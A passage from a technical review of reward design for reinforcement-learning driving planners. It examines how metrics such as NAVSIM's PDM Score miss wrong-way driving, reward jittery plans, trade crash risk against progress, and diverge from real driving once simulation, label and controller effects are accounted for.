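| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| GRPO, Extended PDM Score as reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, equally weighted sum | 89.1 | 62.5 | 96.8 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| PPO with constraints | 98.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 53.6 |

With the Extended PDM Score as its reward, the policy drove farther and crashed more. Progress varies continuously, so it can separate the plans in a group even when they all pass the gates. The reward also encourages the policy to approach the limits. In *FlowR2A*, where the score is an input to the planner instead of a reward, Li and colleagues observe that high-scoring plans tend to come close to violating a rule. Before they refined the method, requesting a higher score produced worse plans.

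Replacing the product with a sum made the results worse still, because the policy could make up for violations with progress. Girgis and colleagues also tried weights based on the imitation policy's weaknesses, giving 80% of the weight to staying on the road. Even though the signals were standardized separately, this version scored only 62.3 in the first stage, below the imitation policy. Adjusting the weights during training seems to have mattered more than removing the multiplication.

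Constrained GRPO had the best result in the first stage, but PPO with the same constraints did better in the second, where the policy has to recover from unusual positions. PPO needs an additional network to estimate expected rewards, which here was another three-billion-parameter model. Constrained GRPO passed the drivable-area gate in 92.8% of first-stage scenes, short of its 99% training target. Girgis and colleagues warn that a target the policy can't reach may stall training on everything else.

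ReCogDrive improved with the PDM Score as its reward, so multiplied gates don't always prevent learning. But that score had two gates instead of four, and ReCogDrive's imitation policy already passed the drivable-area gate in 95.1% of scenes on the easier navtest. A policy that usually passes has some successful plans in most of its groups, so the gates cancel fewer of its rewards.

### A simple reward at large scale

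Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for a reward with very few parts. Their policy drives complete routes in simulation, and its reward at each moment $t$ is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod_j p_{j,t} - T$$

$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{j,t}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case the factor reduces the reward. A collision ends the drive and incurs an extra penalty $T$ of 1.

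CaRL's reward also applies penalties as multipliers, but a crash cancels only future rewards. If the car otherwise drives without penalties, a drive that crashes after 40% of the route earns 39 points, and one that crashes after 80% earns 79. A score that sets every crash to zero would be the same for both drives. CaRL's policy therefore earns more reward as it improves, long before it can finish a route safely.

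Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one from Roach, an earlier policy for the CARLA simulator. Roach adds up separate rewards for matching a desired speed, position and heading calculated by hand-written rules. These rules give more detailed guidance, but they can reward the wrong behaviour. Some policies learned to wait at green lights because standing still during the next red light would earn an easy reward for matching the desired speed.

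Both versions used PPO, which updates the network from batches of simulated steps. With 256 steps per batch, Roach's reward led to a higher driving score than the simple one (34 against 21, out of 100). With 1,024 steps, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because many of the policies trained with it had learned to barely drive. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches make updates smoother, so training is less likely to escape a poor solution.

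Large batches let many simulators run in parallel. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps raised CaRL's driving score from 31 to 64. Training took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. A rule-based planner with special instructions for each type of test scenario still scored higher, at 73. In nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, just below PDM-Closed.

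These results support simple rewards only when there is enough simulation, since the detailed reward worked better with small batches. CaRL also gets the exact positions of the road and other vehicles from the simulator. A policy that drives from camera images has a harder task, and each of its training steps takes more compute.

Jaeger and colleagues' objection to hand-written planners also applies to the PDM Score, which measures progress relative to PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner. CaRL's reward doesn't compare the policy with another planner.

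### Staying close to the imitation policy

A policy trained only on the reward can lose skills that the reward doesn't measure. Most methods therefore penalize it for moving away from the imitation policy. GRPO's standard objective does this with the KL term, while ReCogDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 add an imitation loss.

In the ideal case, training with the KL penalty leads to the same optimal policy as in the derivation of DPO, $\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. Two plans with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had after imitation learning. This preserves habits that the rules don't cover, such as where people usually position the car within a lane. Because GRPO rescales rewards and limits updates, the policy it trains matches this formula only approximately.

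The same formula shows that the penalty can keep the policy from preferring a safer plan. Suppose the imitation policy is 100 times as likely to swerve late past the van as to leave plenty of room. Leaving room scores 0.375 more, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its probability relative to the late swerve grows by a factor of $e^{3.75}$, or about 43. The late swerve is still more than twice as likely. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 1,800, and leaving room becomes about 18 times as likely as the late swerve.

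Li and colleagues measured this trade-off in ReCogDrive by changing the weight of the imitation loss.

| Weight of imitation loss | PDMS |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 85.9 |
| 0.01 | 89.6 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 |

With the smallest weight, training collapsed and the policy ended below its starting score of 86.8. The largest weight kept the policy too close to the imitation policy.

A penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close. Girgis and colleagues used one with $\beta = 0.02$, but the average distance from the human path still grew from 2.5 to 6.9 metres when the reward was the Extended PDM Score. Constrained GRPO, with the same penalty, ended at 3.4 metres. DiffusionDriveV2 kept an imitation loss, yet its measure of variety among plans fell from 42.3 to 30.3. Some of that drop is desirable, since many of the original plans were bad.

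Rawal and colleagues leave out the penalty when they train NoRD with Dr. GRPO. Their imitation policy was weak, so less of its behavior was worth preserving, and large changes could improve it more.

### Recorded scenes and closed-loop rollouts

ReCogDrive's planner makes one plan from a recorded moment and gets one reward covering the next four seconds. Li and colleagues would prefer to let the policy explore by driving, but they use NAVSIM's replayed traffic because a fully interactive simulator is very hard to build. The policy can try many plans from the same starting point, but the reward can't include anything that happens after the four seconds, so a plan can score well and still leave the car badly placed for the next turn.

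In a closed-loop rollout, where the policy keeps replanning, training adds up the rewards along the way:

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If the car drifts towards the kerb over several decisions and then leaves the road, the lost reward counts against all of those decisions. The policy is also trained to recover from its own mistakes. But it is harder to learn which decision caused the failure, because one outcome depends on many decisions.

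CaRL learns from rollouts like these, and its nuPlan results suggest that training on them helps a planner handle reactive traffic. Its score was 0.7 points lower when other vehicles reacted to it than when they replayed their recorded motion. The score of Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, dropped 6.9 points, from 89.6 to 82.7. The two planners differ in other ways, so closed-loop training may not explain the whole difference.

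A policy that drives from cameras needs a new image after every move. RAD, a system from 2025, gets these images from real scenes reconstructed with 3D Gaussian splatting. Zou and colleagues say it is meant to narrow the gap between simulation and real driving, since earlier closed-loop training mostly used game-engine simulators such as CARLA. RAD's policy can learn from realistic views of places the human driver never reached, but the simulator has to render those views throughout training.

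## What the rules leave out or judge badly

Predicted scores, preference pairs and rewards all steer a policy towards what the rules measure, so any gap in the rules carries over into training. Zhu and colleagues looked for such gaps in the PDM Score to find out whether a higher score is still good evidence of better driving once a policy has been trained to raise it.

Zhu and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In one, they changed only one aspect of a plan and checked whether the score changed. In the other, they compared released policies before and after optimization. Most of these comparisons were between an imitation-trained policy and its reinforcement-learning version, and one was between a policy with and without TOAD's search. They ran every policy themselves, so some of their scores differ slightly from the published ones. They treated a change as clear only if it held up when they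 resampled both single scenes and whole recorded drives, and passed a significance test adjusted for the number of comparisons.

### Driving on the wrong side of the road

The PDM Score gives no weight to driving direction, and a plan in the oncoming lane can still pass the drivable-area gate because that lane is also drivable. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans. One plan in each pair follows the centre of the route, and the other has the same speeds but runs 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side, against the direction of traffic. They kept 42 pairs from 37 navhard scenes. In every pair, both plans passed both gates, had the same time-to-collision and comfort results, and differed in progress by less than 0.1 metres.

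The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, yet the mean PDM Score of the two groups differed by only 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulator had detected the violation, but the formula discarded it. When Zhu and colleagues recomputed the score with driving direction as a weighted term, the wrong-way plans lost 0.157 at a weight of 2 and 0.278 at a weight of 5. They lost 0.797 when direction was used as a gate.

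Even when the score includes driving direction, some wrong-way driving goes unpenalized. The rule adds up the distance driven against traffic within a sliding one-second window. Less than 2 metres carries no penalty, 2 to 6 metres halves the subscore, and more than 6 metres sets it to 0. A car driving on the wrong side at walking pace covers less than 2 metres in a second, so it gets the full subscore. Of the 42 wrong-way plans, 11 had a subscore above zero.

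Omissions of this kind are an old problem in reward design. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, including one for missing outcomes. A reward function neither rewards nor penalizes an outcome it doesn't measure, even if its designers care about that outcome.

### What training did to unscored behaviour

Leaving a behaviour out of the score does no harm if the policy has no reason to change that behaviour. The table shows what happened on navtest, in points on a 0-to-100 scale. Only the metric in the first column was part of the original PDM Score.

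| Policy | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | History comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | +4.2 | −1.3 | −5.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | +3.5 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| DiffusionDrive to DiffusionDriveV2 | +2.9 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −9.3 | +0.3 (unclear) |
| Qwen-Drive | +2.6 | −0.1 (unclear) | −1.2 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.3 (unclear) |
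| DrivoR with TOAD | +0.1 (unclear) | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 (unclear) | −0.3 |
| NoRD | +10.8 | +1.7 | +1.4 | +2.1 | +9.7 |

Lane keeping fell in six of the seven comparisons. The smaller ReCogDrive's lane-keeping score fell from 86.0 to 80.2. Each scene either passes or fails this rule, so in about 6 more scenes per 100 the car spent at least two seconds more than half a metre from the lane's centre line. DiffusionDriveV2's largest drop was in history comfort, from 98.4 to 89.1. That subscore also counts a jolt at the start of a plan.

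TOAD shows the same effect without retraining, since it only searches for plans with a higher predicted score. On navhard, Zhu and colleagues found that after one round of search, the plan with the highest predicted score had a true PDM Score 0.8 points higher than before the search, but direction compliance had fallen from 94 to 91 and the Extended PDM Score from 80.9 to 79.5. The plan TOAD returns is safer because TOAD penalizes distance from the original plan. After ten rounds, direction compliance was 93.1 for the returned plan and 90.6 for the one with the highest predicted score.

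NoRD improved on all five measures in the table. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had more room to improve. Its imitation policy failed a gate in 18% of scenes, and a policy that learns to stay on the road will often end up in the correct lane as well. A policy that rarely fails a gate has to gain its remaining points mostly from progress, and may get worse on unscored qualities as a result.

Results from Xu and colleagues, who developed TOAD, fit this explanation. The version they used on navhard has no lane-keeping term in its search target. On the original scenes, where the six policies they tested already scored about 95 on lane keeping, the search lowered that score for all six, by 0.6 to 6.7 points. On the synthetic scenes, where the policies started between 47 and 60, the score rose for four. But Zhu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, and NoRD differs in other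 ways. It assembles its plans from a fixed set of motion segments taken from human driving, which may rule out some odd plans. Qwen-Drive, a vision-language model whose direction compliance hardly changed, was also rewarded for staying near the human path.

Putting the missing rule into the training target seems to prevent the loss. When TOAD's target included driving direction, compliance rose slightly, from 99.3 to 99.4 on original scenes and from 93.7 to 93.9 on synthetic ones, though that version also used a different network and different weights, so the comparison isn't exact. Researchers can train on a rule even when the benchmark doesn't reward it. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* trains a network to predict driving direction and uses the rule to decide which trajectories can serve as training targets, although direction has no weight in the PDM Score it reports.

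### Plans that tie for the top score

Almost every plan passes the comfort check, so it provides almost no guidance even though it is part of the score. One of its six parts can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. On navhard, the harshest moment of a scene reached on average about a third of the limit for DiffusionDrive, DiffusionDriveV2 and human drivers. A policy could therefore drive much more roughly in a typical scene before its score changed.

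Plan-R1, a policy tested in closed-loop driving in nuPlan, learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that counts comfort only as pass or fail. With reactive traffic, reinforcement learning raised its closed-loop score from 81.0 to 87.7 and kept it on the road more often. The average peak in forward jerk rose by 24%, but the share of drives that passed the comfort check fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. With replayed traffic, the peak rose by 18% and the pass rate did not clearly change. The rougher driving was still far from uncomfortable by nuPlan's limits, so this is weak evidence of harm. But it shows that the pass rate can miss most of a change in how the car drives.

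Ties are a more direct problem for training. DiffusionDriveV2 generates 800 candidate plans for each scene. In 274 of the 450 navhard scenes, two or more candidates shared the highest PDM Score despite different amounts of heading jitter. Heading jitter measures how much a plan's turning changes from one half-second step to the next. On average, 147 plans tied for first place. Total heading jitter in these tied groups ranged from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians (25 to 420 degrees), so some of the plans were smooth and others wobbled constantly.

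GRPO gives tied plans identical advantages, so training doesn't favour the smooth ones. DriveDPO's target can distinguish between tied plans, but only by their distance from the human path. The extended score barely helps, since 269 scenes still have plans tied for the top score.

Zhu and colleagues applied three graded comfort scores to existing plans. DiffusionDriveV2 stayed ahead of DiffusionDrive under all three, even though DiffusionDriveV2's plans were much more jittery. The strictest score, which rates a plan by the margin left at its harshest moment, reduced the lead on navhard by 35%. Part of the reason is that NAVSIM scores the motion after its tracking controller has smoothed the plan.

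### Progress gains that come from the gates

The progress subscore also needs careful reading. In the reported averages, a plan that fails a gate counts as making no progress, which gives

$$\text{average EP} = P(\text{pass}) \times \text{average EP among plans that pass}$$

Here $P(\text{pass})$ is the share of plans with a nonzero gate product. The average can rise because the car gets further or because fewer plans fail.

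NoRD's progress score rose by 9.1 points after reinforcement learning because its plans failed less often. Its pass rate went from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress among the passing plans stayed almost the same (84.6 and 84.7). The plans became 0.16 metres per second slower and 0.66 metres shorter. Failing less often is a real improvement, but the name "progress" suggests driving further. For Qwen-Drive, progress rose by 2.7 points, of which about 1.6 came from the higher pass rate and the rest from driving further.

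The same correction appears to shrink DriveDPO's gain in progress. Adding rule scores to imitation raised average progress from 77.5 to 84.0 and drivable-area compliance from 91.2 to 97.3. If the compliance figure approximates the overall pass rate, progress among passing plans rose only from about 85 to about 86, so most of the apparent gain probably came from the car staying on the road more often.

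### How much crash risk the score accepts

Gates prevent progress from compensating for a crash within a single plan, but progress can still outweigh crashes across many plans. Knox and colleagues devised a way to measure the extent of this trade-off. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied the reward functions of 10 in detail. Nine had enough information to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave a higher value to the drive that ended in a crash.

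The researchers then calculated the crash rate above which each reward function scores staying parked higher than driving. Even for the strictest of the nine, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate of crashes per kilometre for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

The PDM Score passes the simpler test, since a crash with another vehicle scores 0 and a car that never moves on an open road scores 0.583. It does worse on the tolerance test. If setting off scores 1 when all goes well and 0 when the car crashes, setting off has a higher average score than standing still whenever the chance of a crash is below 41.7%. With the extended score, standing still scores 11/16, so the break-even chance is 31%.

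Small gains in progress can also outweigh substantial risks in the score. In the street with the parked van, the plan that leaves plenty of room covers 36 metres and scores 0.958. Suppose a bolder plan covers all 40 metres and scores 1, or 0 if it crashes. Its average score is higher as long as it crashes less than 4.2% of the time. At that crash rate, a car that took the same risk every 40 metres would crash about once per kilometre. The simulator involves no chance, but the policy can't detect what a parked van hides, so it still faces this kind of choice.

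One argument for a small collision penalty is that a policy that still drives badly may learn not to move if crashes are punished very heavily. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a competent policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it during training. Most methods trained on the PDM Score already start from an imitation policy, so they can use the first remedy.

The tolerance matters more now that the best policies match human drivers on the PDM Score. In the comparison table in *FPD-Drive*, two policies match the human average and two exceed it. *DriveZero*, one of the two that match it, fails the time-to-collision check in 4% of scenes and makes up for it with extra progress. At this level, a further rise in the total could come from safer or faster driving, and only the subscores can show which.

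Choosing the weights means deciding whose interests count. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh the outcomes differently, and that driving culture varies by region. In DrivoR, Kirby and colleagues keep the predicted subscores separate so that users can easily change the weights after training, but someone still has to decide how many metres of progress justify a given risk.

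### Adding more rules

The simplest response to an omission is to add rules, as NAVSIM's extended score does. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing navtest plans with it, ReCogDrive's gains shrank by about half. DiffusionDriveV2's gain fell from 2.9 points to 0.3, with a margin of error that includes zero, and TOAD's tiny gain became a small loss. NoRD kept most of its improvement.

Rescoring leaves out the official test's second stage, in which the policies plan again from synthetic starting points, and the extended comfort part of the score. Zhu and colleagues ran the full two-stage test for four of the pairs. The table compares the results with those from open-loop plans for the same 450 navhard scenes.

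| Policy | PDMS gain, open-loop | EPDMS gain, same plans | Two-stage EPDMS, before and after | Extended comfort in stage 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | +10.5 | +7.7 | 27.8 → 27.0 | 76.4 → 32.9 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | +7.9 | +6.0 | 26.3 → 25.5 | 76.9 → 20.4 |
| Qwen-Drive | +6.3 | +6.2 | 30.3 → 30.6 | 81.3 → 34.2 |
| NoRD | +15.2 | +14.5 | 17.8 → 25.7 | 60.4 → 65.3 |

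For three of the four policies, the combined change is statistically unclear, and for both versions of ReCogDrive it is slightly negative. All three still stayed on the road more often and made more progress in both stages, but their extended comfort, which compares the motion from two consecutive plans, collapsed. After reinforcement learning, these policies changed their plans sharply from one moment to the next.

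Extended comfort makes up 2/16 of the weighted average, so drops of 44 to 57 points could lower the total by roughly 5 to 7 points, which is close to the size of the gains that disappeared. However, the policies were also given rendered images instead of real photographs, and the results don't separate the two causes.

None of these policies trained on the extended score, so the test shows what the old training target left out but not how well a policy trained on a better target would perform. Girgis and colleagues did train a policy on the extended score, and it got worse on that score until they treated the gates as separate constraints. Adding rules reveals more trade-offs, but researchers still need a training method that handles them.

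New rules can also be wrong. Knox and colleagues warn against rewards that describe how to drive instead of what driving should achieve. They found such rewards in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, including bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Designers add them because they speed up learning, but they can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a driver from moving away from an erratic vehicle.

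The lane-keeping rule in the extended score is an example. *DriveCritic* found that human drivers pass it in only 87% of navtest scenes, compared with nearly 100% for the rules on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Many of the lane-keeping failures had good reasons, such as edging sideways to get past a stopped vehicle.

NAVSIM's filter for human violations handles some of these cases. But it turns off the check the human failed for the whole scene, so a policy that drifts the other way for no reason also gets full marks on that check. The filter also doesn't help when the human slowed down sensibly. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes it as applying only where the human's subscore is 0, and slow progress gives a low subscore rather than 0.

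### Human and model judgement

Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss how road users interact, such as whether a car yields at the right moment. A person watching the scene can judge this, and several projects have tried to capture that judgement.

*DriveCritic* collects pairs of plans on which the rules and human preferences are likely to disagree. Each pair contains the human driver's plan and one from a fixed vocabulary of plans. In the lane-keeping pairs, one plan keeps to its lane and the other leaves the centre but makes more progress. In the progress pairs, both plans pass every other check and the vocabulary plan is faster. The paper's main author, who has more than five years of research experience in the field, labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those too ambiguous to judge. The human driver's plan won 91.7% of the lane-keeping pairs and 60.4% of the progress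 pairs.

The researchers then fine-tuned a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to make the same choices. Its inputs are three camera views, an overhead map showing both plans, the car's current motion, and the subscores for progress and lane keeping.

| Method | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Extended PDM Score | 41.4% |
| The base model without fine-tuning | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 without fine-tuning | 55.2% |
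| Conventional classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic's model | 76.0% |

The score agrees with annotators on 41.4% of pairs, which is below chance, mainly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In the progress group, the faster plan has the higher score by construction, so the score is wrong whenever the annotator prefers the human's plan, and its agreement in this group can't exceed 39.6%. In the lane-keeping group, the lane term has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so the plan that keeps to its lane scores higher unless the other is more than 0.4 ahead on progress. The comparison also appears to use the score without NAVSIM's human filter. With the filter, both plans would pass lane keeping wherever the human had left the centre, and the human's faster plan would always score higher. This result is evidence that the score fails in these situations,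 but it doesn't measure how often they occur on the road.

DriveCritic agreed with the annotator in 76.0% of pairs, slightly less than the 78.2% (912 of 1,166) that always choosing the human driver's plan would achieve. The model isn't told which plan is the human's, but it could learn to recognize it. The researchers labelled the human plan as preferred in the training set's lane-keeping pairs without collecting judgements. GPT-5 labelled the progress pairs, with 82% accuracy when checked against the test set. The model may therefore have learned partly to identify human driving, which imitation learning already rewards.

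The model's choice also depends on the order of the two plans. When the researchers swapped them, its choice stayed the same in 81.8% of pairs. The model doesn't use information over time, so it can make mistakes when traffic lights change. The pairs had a single annotator, so it is unknown how often two experienced drivers would agree on them.

Ratings from several people, such as the 0-to-10 scores in Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset, address the last problem. Each scene has three rated trajectories, and a new plan gets its rater feedback score from the one it resembles closely enough. *DriveCritic* objects that the ratings are expensive and that, without a public scoring guide, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear.

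According to *SimWAM* (2026), the formula also gives at least 4 to a plan that isn't close to any of the three rated trajectories at both three and five seconds. A plan that hits a pedestrian in a way no rater considered therefore scores 4 or more, while one that copies a trajectory rated 2 scores 2. This would be a serious loophole in training, because a policy could escape a low rating by driving unlike any of the rated trajectories.

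*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model instead of raters to make preference pairs. The driving policy proposes 12 trajectories per scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, receives recent camera images, overhead drawings of the 12 trajectories, the car's speed and its route. It describes the scene, lists important objects, predicts their movements and identifies risks before picking the best trajectory. The method pairs that trajectory with each of the other 11 and trains the policy on all the pairs with the DPO loss. Unlike DriveDPO's pairs, these can reflect anything visible in the images.

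The researchers trained on 2,037 scenes and tested on 479. Distance here is the average gap in metres from the trajectory that raters liked best.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Model-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the best-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and model-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

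The combined method had the highest score, but nearly two-thirds of its gain over the starting policy came from imitating the best-rated human trajectory. Without human-rated data, the model's pairs raised the score by only 0.15 and moved the plans further from what people preferred. This happened because the model's picks had an average rating of 7.30, only slightly above the 7.23 for the trajectories that were already most likely under the policy.

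Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that training on the model-made pairs worked better than training on the human ones because the model-made pairs expose the policy to more varied mistakes. Each scene has 11 model-made pairs and three from human ratings, so the number of pairs may matter more than their source.

Developers can also train policies directly on human feedback. TrajHF, a 2025 system that both *DriveCritic* and Xu and colleagues' paper on TOAD mention, fine-tunes a trajectory generator with reinforcement learning from human feedback to match driving styles. *DriveCritic* proposes using its own model to supply preferences for such systems at scale. But people can prefer a style for reasons unrelated to safety, and a model trained on one annotator's choices would pass on that person's tastes.

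On current evidence, human and model judgements work best as an addition to the rules. Nearly all the plans in *DriveCritic* pass the safety checks, so its model had little training in distinguishing a crash from a near miss. *VL-DPO* measures success by ratings and distance and reports no collision rate. The rules are still more dependable for rejecting a plan that leads to a collision, as long as the simulated collision matches what would happen on the road.

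## Where the simulation departs from real driving

A rule can only score the motion that the simulator produces. If a simulated car stays on the road through a bend where a real one would slide off, the drivable-area check still returns 1, and training treats the plan as good. Shang and colleagues named this as the second limit of DriveDPO. Many of these simulation errors shift scores in a predictable direction.

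### Traffic that does not react

Suppose another car is coming up from behind in the next lane on the street with the parked van. A plan that pulls out just in front of it would make a real driver brake. In NAVSIM's first version, the other car repeats its recorded motion, and the plan loses no points if the gap is barely large enough. If the gap is too small and the other car hits the tested car from behind, NAVSIM does not count the collision as the tested car's fault. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of fault gives little importance to the scene behind the car. Aggressive cut-ins therefore tend to score too high when traffic is replayed.

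The simulation can also overrate very defensive driving, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* points out. A policy that keeps well away from everyone scores well on the collision and time-to-collision checks for four seconds, but in reactive traffic it may never take a gap and can end up stuck.

Plans that depend on another driver's cooperation score too low. Merging into dense traffic often works only because someone makes room. A replayed driver makes room only if the recorded car merged at the same place and about the same time. A plan that merges a second earlier may hit a car that would have yielded in real traffic, and so score 0.

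### A four-second plan that never changes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a queue of stopped cars 75 metres ahead. Under a plan to hold that speed, the car covers 60 metres in four seconds and ends 15 metres from the queue. The time to collision is 1.0 seconds, just above NAVSIM's limit of 0.9, so the plan passes every check and gets full marks for progress. To stop in the remaining 15 metres, the car would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², nearly twice the comfort limit. A plan that brakes gently from the start is safer, but it can lose marks for progress.

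Small driving habits can also cause failures after the four seconds end. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the example of a policy that drives slightly too slowly and might lose about 2% of its progress subscore. On a longer route, the same policy may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. The paper proposes this "snowball effect" as a possible cause of the difference between results on the two kinds of test, but does not measure it.

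The simulation holds each plan fixed, which can make the score too low or too high. If the car clips the kerb in the last second of a plan, the plan scores 0, although in real driving the policy would have received several new camera images by then and might have corrected the mistake. The score is too high for a policy whose plans are each acceptable but contradict one another from one moment to the next.

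Dauner and colleagues measured the effect of both simplifications by comparing PDM Scores with results from nuPlan's closed-loop test. The two agreed better when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, and when planners replanned twice a second instead of ten times. Agreement also improved as the PDM Score's horizon grew from 2 to 8 seconds, although traffic is hard to predict that far ahead.

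### Errors in the labels

The simulator takes the positions of other road users from labelled boxes. A box half a metre too far to one side can make a safe pass count as a collision, and a missing box lets a planned path go through a real obstacle without penalty.

*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. It reports overlapping boxes for 3.5% of the 1,715 moving vehicles examined in recordings of 288 difficult NAVSIM scenes. Few of those vehicles can really have crashed, so most of the overlaps are presumably labelling errors.

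NAVSIM's scene filter removes many of these errors, but it checks only the human trajectory. A misplaced box two metres to the side of that trajectory passes the filter and affects only the plans that go there, including many of the 8,192 anchors. The second version's filter for human violations also checks only the human trajectory. The remaining errors therefore mostly affect plans that differ from the human one, and can make those plans look worse or better than they are.

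### Simplified vehicle motion

The kinematic bicycle model ignores tyre forces, so hard manoeuvres score too high. For example, a car that takes a bend with a radius of 12 metres at 10 metres per second has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r = 100/12 = 8.3$ m/s², which is more than tyres can normally provide on a wet road. NAVSIM's comfort limit of 4.89 m/s² has no effect because the simulator records no sideways acceleration. The turning rate of 0.83 radians per second is within the limit of 0.95. The plan can therefore pass even though a real car might slide into the oncoming lane.

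The tracking controller can also cause failures that were not in the plan. Zhu and colleagues ran the imitation-trained version of Qwen-Drive in closed loop on 288 scenes. The car left the road in 26 scenes when the simulator moved it exactly as planned, and in 66 when a controller and the bicycle model followed the plans.

### How the controller smooths a plan

More often, the controller makes a plan look better by removing much of its roughness before scoring. Zhu and colleagues compared the sharpest acceleration in the plans with that in the simulated motion, before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows averages on navtest in m/s². The Qwen-Drive figures cover only speeding up, while the others also include braking.

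| Policy | Planned, before | Planned, after | Executed, before | Executed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 1.14 | 2.84 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 1.14 | 2.95 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The smaller ReCogDrive's planned peak grew by a factor of 2.5, while the executed peak grew by about a third. Qwen-Drive's planned peak also more than doubled, but its simulated car accelerated slightly more gently than before. These peaks don't directly measure how much of each plan the controller discards, so Zhu and colleagues edited plans and scored them again.

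One test smoothed DiffusionDriveV2's plans by replacing each inner waypoint with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This moved waypoints by an average of 0.42 metres on navhard and removed 70% of the heading jitter, but the mean PDM Score changed by only 0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale. Another test evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans without changing their paths. The largest planned acceleration or braking fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and the score changed by 0.0002.

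A reward computed this way gives a policy almost no incentive to plan smoothly. In one scene, a visibly wobbly DiffusionDriveV2 plan scored 0.979, while the human trajectory scored 0.878. The wobble may be harmless if the real car's controller removes it as the simulator's does, so the score is too high only to the extent that the two controllers differ.

### Gains that reverse when the car replans

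Zhu and colleagues then tested whether gains from optimization persist after a change to the execution interface, the part of the simulator that turns a requested trajectory into motion. They ran the 288 scenes mentioned above in World Engine, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes. Its developers had selected these scenes because another policy failed in them. The policy replans every half second for four seconds, while other road users replay their recorded motion.

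Each policy drove every scene with two interfaces, tracking and playback. With tracking, NAVSIM's controller and bicycle model follow the plan. With playback, the simulator places the car exactly where the plan puts it half a second later, at the speed the plan implies. The first plan in each scene was the same under both interfaces. The table gives PDM Scores from 0 to 1, with changes calculated before rounding. For TOAD, "before" means the same policy without the search.

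| Policy | Tracking, before → after | Change | Playback, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

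Reinforcement learning improved Qwen-Drive and both versions of ReCogDrive with tracking but made them worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking, but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

The reversal depends on replanning. When Zhu and colleagues held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the whole four seconds, switching the trained policy from tracking to playback changed its score by only 0.005. To see what replanning adds, they split each change of speed under playback into two parts:

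$$\Delta v = \underbrace{(p_2 - p_1)}_{\text{change the old plan intended}} + \underbrace{(q - p_2)}_{\text{revision by the new plan}}$$

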